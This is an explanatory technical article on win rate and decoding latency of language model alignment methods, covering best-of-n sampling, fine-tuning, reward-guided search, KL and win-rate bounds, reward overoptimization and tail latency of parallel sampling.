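# Win rate and decoding latency of alignment methods for language models

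## What win rate and decoding latency are

Aligning a language model means changing what it produces so that people prefer its responses, for example because they find them more helpful or less harmful. Developers can retrain the model, or they can leave it unchanged and either pick the best of several finished responses or steer a response while the model is writing it. Anyone choosing between these methods needs to know at least their win rate and decoding latency. The win rate is how often a method's responses are preferred to those of another model, usually the same model before alignment. Decoding latency is the time a user waits while the model produces the response. A higher win rate often comes with higher latency, since methods that skip retraining mostly work by generating extra text that the user never sees.

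### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it draws a special end marker. A response of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs, which must happen one after another because each needs the previous token as input. *Optimus* (2026), a paper on serving an alternative kind of model, says that latency grows linearly with output length because of this dependence.

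Processing a prompt token takes much less time than generating a response token. Serving software processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel during a phase called prefill, which also produces the first token of the response. The decode phase then generates the rest, one token per step. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) explain in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* that each decode step has to read the model's weights and the request's stored state from memory to compute one token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits decoding speed, and the processor's arithmetic units sit partly idle. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, take up roughly 16 GB, and generating a 500-token response for a single user requires reading them about 500 times.

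Production records show the same pattern. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform over a year. Median completion time rose in proportion to response length and barely changed with prompt length, even though users sent about fourteen times as many tokens as they received. Prompt length did affect the wait before the first token. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide gives developers a similar rule of thumb, that halving the output tokens may cut latency by about half. An alignment method that makes responses longer will therefore make them slower, other things being equal.

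### Rewards, drift and four kinds of method

The reference model is the model before alignment, and the aligned model is compared with it. A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. To train it, developers have people mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, then adjust the model until the preferred response tends to score higher. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) uses a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one response to the other.

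The reward score only approximates what people want. Reward overoptimization occurs when a method keeps raising the score after real quality has stopped improving or started to fall. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, which can be raised just by padding the response. A trained reward model has subtler flaws, but a method that searches hard enough for high scores will tend to find them.

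One safeguard is to keep the aligned model close to the reference model. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the aligned model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the reference model's probability. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

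The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier a response is under the aligned model than under the reference model, averaged over many responses from the aligned model. Identical models have a divergence of zero. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example in which the reference model gives only two responses, one good and one bad, with equal probability. If alignment raises the probability of the good response to 3/4, the divergence is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or about 0.13 with natural logarithms. If the aligned model always gives the good response, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

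Many alignment methods aim, in theory, for the highest expected reward minus a penalty proportional to this divergence. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its old abilities. Mudgal and colleagues use the divergence as a proxy for lost ability and reward overoptimization, and they restrict their comparisons to values below 10 because models beyond that show clear signs of overfitting. The proxy is imperfect because KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, and a model can change a lot without getting worse.

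Four kinds of method recur in the literature, and they spend their computation at different times.

- Policy-gradient fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that responses with high reward become more likely; the standard algorithm is PPO, proximal policy optimization. It spends its computation in training, before any user sends a request.
- Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, samples n full responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward score. It spends its computation on every request, and it cannot choose until the samples are complete.
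- Reward-guided beam search keeps several unfinished responses, extends them all, discards those that score worst and repeats. It too spends its computation on every request, but it does the scoring and discarding along the way.
- Guided decoding relies on a prefix scorer, a model that predicts from an unfinished response the reward the finished one will get, and uses the prediction to shift the odds of the next token or to choose among several short continuations. Once developers have trained the scorer, the method spends its computation at each token or each block of tokens.

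Mudgal and colleagues note that a fine-tuned model is efficient to run but its reward is fixed during training, while methods that keep the model frozen let the operator change the reward later.

### Win rate

To measure a win rate, an evaluator takes a prompt, obtains one response from the method and one from the comparison model, and shows both to a judge. The judge is the person or model that decides which response is better. After many prompts,

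$$\text{win rate}=\Pr(\text{win})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{tie}).$$

A model scores exactly 0.5 against itself under this formula. Both responses come from the same distribution, so a win is as likely as a loss. Since the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie add up to 1, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie is 0.5. In the two-response toy model, the reference model wins a quarter of the comparisons against itself and ties half of them, so its win rate is 0.25 + 0.5/2 = 0.5. The aligned model, which gives the good response three times in four, wins 3/8 of the comparisons against the reference and ties half of them, so its win rate is 0.375 + 0.5/2 = 0.625.

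Papers differ on whether a tie counts as half a win. Mudgal and colleagues count only strict wins. Under their definition, the toy reference model scores 0.25 against itself and the aligned model scores 0.375, which a careless reader would mistake for a loss. The choice of definition can matter a good deal for short answers or when the judge may declare a tie, but it makes a negligible difference for long responses with finely graded scores, where ties are rare.

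Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate against the reference model equals the average rank of a method's responses among the reference model's own, again with ties counted as half. A win rate of 0.8 means that the method's response outranks, on average, 80% of the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Win rate ignores margins, so a method whose responses are always slightly better earns the same win rate as one whose responses are always vastly better.

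In that paper the reward model is also the judge, which simplifies the mathematics and allows a proof that best-of-n wins at most n/(n+1) of the time. Most practical evaluations use a different judge. If one model both guides the method and decides the winner, the evaluation can't detect reward overoptimization, because the winner is decided by the same score that the method has inflated. A separate judge can expose the problem, though judges have biases of their own.

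### Measures of waiting

The vocabulary of latency is less settled than one might expect. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a working draft rather than an adopted standard, sets out definitions because papers and benchmarks attach the same words to different quantities. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the response. It covers prefill and also any time in a queue, so it can be long on a fast machine that happens to be busy. End-to-end latency runs from the same starting point to the last token. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after the first:

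$$\text{time per output token}=\frac{\text{end-to-end latency}-\text{time to first token}}{\text{number of output tokens}-1}.$$

Suppose the first token arrives after 0.5 seconds and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. A response of 501 tokens then takes 10.5 seconds, and one of 251 tokens takes 5.5. If the system streams the response, showing tokens as they arrive, the user mostly notices only the initial half second, because the rest arrives faster than most people read. Gaikwad estimates that even 50 milliseconds per token is about 900 English words a minute, several times faster than most people's reading speed. If the system holds the longer response back until it is complete, the user waits the full 10.5 seconds, and the time to first token equals the end-to-end latency. Best-of-n has this delay because it cannot show a response before selecting one. Reasoning models that hide their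 intermediate thinking also keep the user waiting, and *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) defines a separate measure for them, the time to the first *visible* token.

All of these vary from request to request, so a single average is a poor summary. The median is the time that half of all requests stay within. The 99th percentile, or p99, is the time that 99% stay within and 1% exceed. Tail latency is the general name for such high percentiles. Here are invented response times for two methods, with 100 requests each:

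| | Response times | Mean | Median | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 25 at 3 s, 50 at 4 s, 25 at 5 s | 4 s | 4 s | 5 s |
| Method B | 95 at 3 s, 5 at 23 s | 4 s | 3 s | 23 s |

Methods A and B have the same mean latency, and B has the lower median. But one user in twenty waits 23 seconds for method B, while nobody waits more than 5 seconds for method A.

Anwar and Keshvadi compared two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, on the same model and hardware. Under a light load, their median times to first token were statistically indistinguishable, but at the 95th percentile vLLM's was 8.1 times as long. With only three runs per program, the size of that ratio is uncertain (95% interval 2 to 32), but it is fairly clear that vLLM was slower at that percentile. Over half of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, disappeared when both programs handled long prompts in the same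 way. By default, vLLM processed a long prompt in one uninterrupted step, so other requests had to wait for it to finish.

Tail latency gets worse when a request has to wait for several parallel operations. *The Tail at Scale*, a 2013 article about large web services, gives the classic calculation. If each server is slow for one request in 100, and a user's request needs answers from 100 servers in parallel, about 63% of user requests will be slow, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Any alignment method that waits for the slowest of several parallel samples has a similar problem, though samples that share one machine will not be slow independently.

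Industry benchmarks therefore limit tail latency. MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind the MLPerf speed tests, requires systems in its interactive test of the open model GPT-OSS 120B to keep the p99 of time to first token within 2 seconds, and time per output token within 15 milliseconds. Gaikwad says measuring a p99 reliably takes at least 1,000 requests. Anwar and Keshvadi decline to report one because their lightest runs had fewer than 200 requests, so the figure would have depended on only one or two of them.

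### Latency, computation and cost

Throughput, which is easy to confuse with speed, is the number of tokens or requests a system completes per second across all its users. Operators group requests into batches because a decode step spends most of its time reading weights, and one reading can serve many requests. Larger batches raise throughput, but they also lengthen queues and slow down individual responses, as Chen, Ye and Zhou (2026) point out in *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving*.

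The same spare capacity lets a model generate several samples in parallel with little extra wait for the user. Sixteen samples of 500 tokens each come to 8,000 tokens, but the model can write them side by side in about 500 steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, using a model of 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Going from 1 to 16 parallel attempts added almost no latency and improved accuracy by nearly 10%. To reach similar accuracy, parallel attempts used about nine times as many tokens as a single longer chain of reasoning but finished 1.6 times faster. These figures come from small batches, where the processor had capacity to spare, and the final answer was chosen by majority vote, which doesn't require running a reward model. At 64 attempts, latency had started to rise and the further gain in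 accuracy was slight.

Token count is a bad guide to waiting time. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work on allocating computation among responses for measuring little besides token count. They treat token use and elapsed time as separate quantities, and they consider beam search alongside best-of-n because a method that works in increments can have a different balance of token use and time.

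Price is separate from latency. A developer who asks OpenAI for several responses to one prompt, on the models that still allow it, pays for the tokens in all of them, including those the developer discards. Sampling sixteen responses can therefore multiply the bill for output by sixteen while leaving the wait nearly unchanged. With Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers pay a premium to get a response of the same length and quality sooner, because the same model runs at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed.

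## Theory of the win rate that best-of-n can reach

Best-of-n is the easiest of the four methods to analyse because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the reference model's responses. Its win rate and KL divergence have short formulas, which show how much each extra sample can add. The formulas assume that the same reward model chooses the response and judges the comparison. With a different judge, a larger n can make the responses worse, and theorists disagree about how serious a drawback this is.

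### The distribution and the win-rate bound

Fix a prompt and suppose that no two responses have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns $y$ when all n samples score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself. Samples are independent, so its probability is

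$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

Beirami and colleagues use an example with three possible responses, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns the best one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, and the worst with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.008.

The win rate of best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward doesn't change it. A response's rank $u$, the share of the reference model's responses that it outscores, can therefore replace its reward. If every response is very improbable, the reference model's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest rank among $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows.

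Comparing best-of-n with the reference model takes n + 1 responses drawn from the reference model. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring of the first n, and the last serves as the reference model's response. All n + 1 come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest. The reference model's response therefore wins with probability 1/(n+1), and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

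Ties can only lower this figure. Suppose that k of the n + 1 responses share the top score, where k is at least 2. The reference model's response is among them with probability k/(n+1), and best-of-n then gets only half a win. Its average loss is therefore k/(2(n+1)), which is 1/(n+1) when k is 2 and more when k is larger. So n/(n+1) is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the bound is usually tight. If no response has a probability above δ, the true win rate is at most (n−1)δ/2 below the bound. For n = 16 and a model whose most likely response has a probability of one in a thousand, the gap is less than one percentage point.

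### The KL bound and diminishing returns

The density $nu^{n-1}$ also gives the KL divergence. Best-of-n makes a response of rank $u$ exactly $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n's own responses:

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) recounts that papers long quoted this formula as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The integral treats every rank as a separate response, but a real response covers an interval of ranks. Merging those ranks into one outcome can reduce the KL divergence but never increase it.

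Their toy model with one good and one bad response, equally likely, makes the error plain. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n samples are bad, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The exact divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log 2-h(2^{-n}),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

It can never exceed log 2, the divergence of a model that always gives the good response. The formula, by contrast, grows without limit.

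| n | Win-rate bound | KL bound | Toy model: win rate | Toy model: exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Real prompts can resemble the toy model. Beirami and colleagues gave Gemma 9B, a small open model, questions that allow little variety in the answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the formula was well above the true divergence by n = 20. For long, open-ended responses, the formula is accurate at moderate n. Published comparisons that relied on it therefore never made best-of-n look better than it was, and on some prompts they made it look worse.

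Returns diminish quickly. Going from 1 sample to 4 can add 30 percentage points to the win rate, going from 4 to 16 can add another 14, and going from 16 to 64 can add only about 4. One more sample raises the bound by 1/((n+1)(n+2)), and halving the share of lost comparisons takes roughly twice as many samples. The KL bound keeps growing by about log 4, or 1.39, with each quadrupling of n once n is large, so best-of-n keeps moving away from the reference model while the win rate barely changes.

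### The best possible trade-off

Policy-gradient fine-tuning usually aims at the KL-regularized objective, in which β sets the size of the penalty on divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

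where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With this definition, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi^*_\beta$. In the toy model, with rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response 73% of the time.

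For a real language model, the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Fine-tuning trains the model to approximate the optimum. Best-of-n does not use the objective, but two results from 2024 suggest that it comes close to the optimum.

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n, for $n=e^\Delta$, with the optimal policy under a KL divergence cap of Δ. They proved that the two expected rewards become equal as responses grow longer. They also proved that any method that stays within the cap and nearly matches the optimal reward must have nearly the optimal distribution, so best-of-n approaches the optimal policy.

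The analysis makes the strong assumptions that the model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens. The cap on divergence also grows in proportion to response length, so n grows exponentially with length. A 500-token response needs about 148 samples at a divergence of 0.01 per token, and about 72 billion at 0.05. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same question for a Markov chain, in which each token depends on the ones just before it.

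Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) studied win rate instead of expected reward. According to Beirami and colleagues' summary, they found that best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence when every response is very improbable. Informally, if the goal is win rate, a response's reward is its rank $u$, so the optimal density is proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. Best-of-n's density is proportional to $u^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log u}$. Near the top of the ranking, where $u$ is close to 1, $\log u$ is almost equal to $u-1$, so the two densities have nearly the same shape for a suitable $\beta$.

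At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the highest win rate that any method could reach is about 0.804, and best-of-4 itself reaches 0.8. For best-of-16, the gap between the two is about 0.0001. Beirami and colleagues show that drawing responses until one passes a reward threshold gives a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than best-of-n does.

Fine-tuning can therefore beat best-of-n's win rate by only a very small margin, if at all, at a given KL divergence if the reward model that selects the response is also the judge. Its remaining advantage is that it needs only one sample per request.

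### When someone else is the judge

Here, $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $r^*$ is true quality. How far best-of-n falls short of some better target model $\pi^*$ depends on how theorists measure quality.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure expected true reward, on a scale from 0 to $R$. They make two assumptions. The reward model has a small mean squared error on the reference model's responses,

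$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\right],$$

and the reference model gives reasonable probability to the target model's responses. They express the second condition through a coverage coefficient $C$, the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over the target's responses, which is large when the target often gives responses that the reference model hardly ever produces. Up to constant factors, best-of-n's shortfall in true reward is then at most

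$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, because more samples make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second term grows, because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the responses it promotes most include those that the reward model overrates. Choosing n to balance the terms leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. The lower limit for any method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.01, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.046 for best-of-n and the lower limit is 0.01.

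Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches the lower limit. It weights each candidate linearly by how far its score exceeds a threshold, then accepts or rejects candidates at random according to those weights. This is more cautious than taking the highest-scoring candidate, and the algorithm's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Best-of-n matches its rate only under a stricter condition, uniform coverage, in which the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is modest for every response, not just on average. They expect this condition to fail for most language models because the largest ratio can be exponentially large.

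Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict. Block is an author of both papers. The new analysis measures win rate against the reference model, as decided by true quality, and it replaces both assumptions. The reward model's error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, is now how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two reference responses is better, with half weight when only one of them declares a tie. For coverage, Sriraman and Block use

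$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\max\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-M,\;0\right)\right],$$

the part of the target's probability that lies beyond M times the reference model's. The shortfall in win rate is, up to constants, at most

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})+\mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

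As before, reducing one term increases the other. But this time, best-of-n with a well-chosen n guarantees a shortfall within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee.

The results are consistent because a method can have a high win rate and a low average reward at once. Suppose nearly all of a model's responses are decent, with true rewards spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.51. One in a thousand has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it the top score. The reward model ranks everything else perfectly, so it misranks only about one pair in 500.

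Best-of-31 has the highest win rate in this example, about 94%. It returns a disaster about 3% of the time, but each disaster counts as only one lost comparison. Its average true reward is 0.494, below the unmodified model's 0.504. The best n for average reward is 3. Because win rate ignores margins, a method can score well by gaining slightly on most prompts, even if it occasionally does much worse. Sriraman and Block point out that the lower bounds for expected reward rely on errors of this kind, confined to a small set of improbable responses.

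They argue that win rate is usually the more natural measure. Reward models learn from comparisons, which rank responses but don't set a scale for their scores. Multiplying every score by ten would change the squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. This argument is good for style or general helpfulness but weaker for safety, where a single harmful response may outweigh many slightly better ones. When every response is either right or wrong, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, and both papers find tuned best-of-n optimal.

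The performance of best-of-n depends on tuning n, which is hard to do when true quality is unknown. As a safeguard, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n samples and returning one at random from the top n/M. With n = 64 and M = 16, that means one of the best four. Extra samples then do no harm, although someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block also prove that the cautious algorithm of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse than this rule on win rate. They note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat that algorithm or matched it with fewer samples.

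Many benchmarks compare a method with a strong outside model instead of the reference model. The guarantee for best-of-n still holds if the outside model assigns each response at most L times the probability that the reference model does, but the error term grows by a factor of L.

### Predicting when a larger n starts to hurt

The bounds show that n can be too large, but they don't give the best n for a particular prompt. Three papers from 2026 try to predict it from the upper tail of the score distribution, the range of extreme scores from which best-of-n picks its responses.

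Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use only the scores. They rescale rewards so that the maximum is 1 and assume that the share of responses within a distance $g$ of the maximum is about $g^{1/\kappa}$. About 10% of responses then score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 2, and about 0.01% do when κ = 0.5. They call a large κ a heavy tail, an unusual use of the term for a bounded score.

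They compare upper bounds on the shortfall when candidates are weighted exponentially by score, which is a softened form of best-of-n, and when they are weighted linearly, as in the cautious algorithm above. Only exponential weighting can pick out the few excellent responses when high scores are rare. If many candidates score near the maximum, linear weighting is better because there is less to gain from separating them and more risk of selecting responses that the reward model overrates.

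The Best-of-Tails method estimates κ separately for each prompt. It takes the K highest scores among n samples and applies the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the i-th highest score. A small estimate leads to weights close to exponential, and a large one to weights close to linear. Hsu and colleagues tested the method with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a simulated preference benchmark. Best-of-n typically improved and then declined, and the cautious rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the cautious rule without the later decline. The estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, however, which is more than many services could afford to draw for one request.

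Scores alone can't reveal whether the highest-scoring responses are actually good. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, add that information by checking true quality on a set of test prompts. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at score rank $u$. The average true quality of best-of-n is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du,$$

with the same density as before. At n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. If $Q$ never falls as the score rises, a larger n never hurts. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ has at most one peak too, and an operator can stop at the first n where another sample brings no gain. Gui and colleagues call the relation between score rank and true quality at the top of the ranking tail calibration.

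Whether $Q$ starts to fall depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose each score is the true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent error. With Gaussian errors, very large errors are so improbable that an extreme score is good evidence of quality, and best-of-n keeps improving towards the best possible response. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it improves and then levels off. With Student-t errors, which have much heavier tails, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-n eventually falls back to the average quality of a random sample.

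Even if a reward model's errors are Gaussian, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random when the errors are largest for bad responses. In one such simulation, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so good overall accuracy does not rule this out.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the responses scored in the top eighth were worse than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other models, any n above 1 lowered correctness. Capping n using separate test data raised correctness by about 9 points across the six combinations.

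Tail calibration predicted very well where a cap would help, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.972, but the spread of the highest scores did worse than chance, at 0.355. This result is a reason to be wary of predictions based on scores alone, though the spread is not the Hill estimate that Best-of-Tails uses, and Gui and colleagues did not test the two methods side by side.

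Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, separate the scores of correct and incorrect responses. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both sets of scores are Gaussian, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The incorrect responses catch up after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

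$$\log n^\star=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

This turning point is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. When the means differ by 1, it comes at about 7 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, but at nearly 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. The same analysis shows that a heavy tail in the overall scores isn't necessarily bad, since accuracy keeps improving if the tail consists mostly of correct responses.

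Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two Gaussians to the scores, takes the one with the higher mean to represent the correct responses, and stops once n passes the estimated turning point. On problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used fewer samples. On the other problems, it didn't improve accuracy.

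The two October papers give different impressions of how common the problem is. Gui and colleagues found it in only one task of five, while Yano and colleagues found that incorrect responses often had the wider spread of scores and concluded that overoptimization may be frequent. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of responses per prompt, which was 32 for Gui and colleagues and 10,000 for Yano and colleagues. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores affects best-of-32 about 3% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

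## Theory of how long each method makes a user wait

Best-of-n needs n responses to reach a win rate of n/(n+1), and the user has to wait for all of them. The calculations here assume that the machine is otherwise idle, can decode every sample at once, and takes 20 milliseconds per token however many samples are running. The wait then depends only on how many tokens the model must write one after another. The test by Wang and colleagues showed that this is fairly realistic for small n, although their model took 44 milliseconds per token. On a busy server, queues and other users' requests make every wait longer than calculated here.

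### Waiting for the longest response

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that one response to a given prompt ends within t tokens. If the n lengths are independent, the probability that all the responses end within t tokens is

$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ responses end by } t)=F(t)^n.$$

About 15% of best-of-16 requests take longer than the p99 latency of a single response, whatever the shape of $F$, because 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15. With 69 samples, half of requests exceed it.

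To get actual waiting times, suppose that response lengths are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Let the median be 300 tokens and the standard deviation of the logarithm, sigma, be 0.6. The length that a share $q$ of best-of-n requests stay within is then

$$t_q=300\,\exp\!\left(0.6\,\Phi^{-1}(q^{1/n})\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

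| n | Median of the longest response | p99 of the longest response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 tokens (6 s) | 1,210 tokens (24 s) |
| 4 | 550 tokens (11 s) | 1,620 tokens (32 s) |
| 16 | 840 tokens (17 s) | 2,080 tokens (42 s) |
| 64 | 1,190 tokens (24 s) | 2,610 tokens (52 s) |

Increasing the number of samples from 1 to 16 multiplies the median wait by 2.8 and the p99 wait by only 1.7. Increasing it from 16 to 64 adds another 7 seconds to the median wait and raises the win rate by at most 4 percentage points.

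Much of the tail comes from the longest of the 16 responses. If the system chooses as soon as 15 are complete, the p99 falls from 2,080 tokens to about 1,220, almost the same as for one response. The win-rate bound drops only from 94.1% to 93.8% if length is unrelated to quality. But if the reward model favours long responses, as many do, the discarded response will often be the one it would have chosen.

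The independence assumption applies to responses to the same prompt. Lengths also differ between prompts, so applying the formula $F(t)^n$ to a service's pooled lengths overestimates the wait. Suppose that half of the prompts always get 100 tokens and the other half always get 1,000. The pooled $F(100)$ is 0.5, so according to the formula, best-of-16 would almost never finish within 100 tokens, although half of the requests do. The correct method is to calculate $F(t)^n$ for each prompt and then average the results.

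The relevant spread is therefore that of lengths for a single prompt, and measurements of it disagree. In *CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025), 13 open models wrote ten responses to each of several thousand prompts. The standard deviation of length averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the dataset, whereas the example's sigma of 0.6 corresponds to 66%. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far responses fall from the median length for their prompt. For a typical prompt, the average distance was between 11.5% and 18.2% of the median, depending on the model and task, compared with 54% in the example. A sigma of 0.2 would be closer to these figures. Best-of-16 would then have a median of about 420 tokens and a p99 of about 570, which fits the remark by Huang and colleagues that its latency grows only modestly with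 n.

Other data suggest that the example is too optimistic. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and 100 responses to each. The p99 was on average 10.8 times the median, compared with 4 times in the example. A lognormal curve fitted the lengths acceptably for 60.3% of the prompts, and a log-t curve, which has a heavier tail, for 93.1%. Part of the disagreement may come from sample size, since ten responses will usually miss a one-in-a-hundred event.

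The paper also offers an explanation for the heavy tail. The chance of stopping at each token varies between responses and is very low in the middle of a JSON object, for example. If very low stopping rates are common enough, the probability that a response exceeds t tokens falls only as a power of t, $t^{-\alpha}$. High percentiles of the longest of n responses then grow as $n^{1/\alpha}$. With α = 2, going from 16 samples to 64 would double the p99 of the longest response, compared with an increase of a quarter in the lognormal example.

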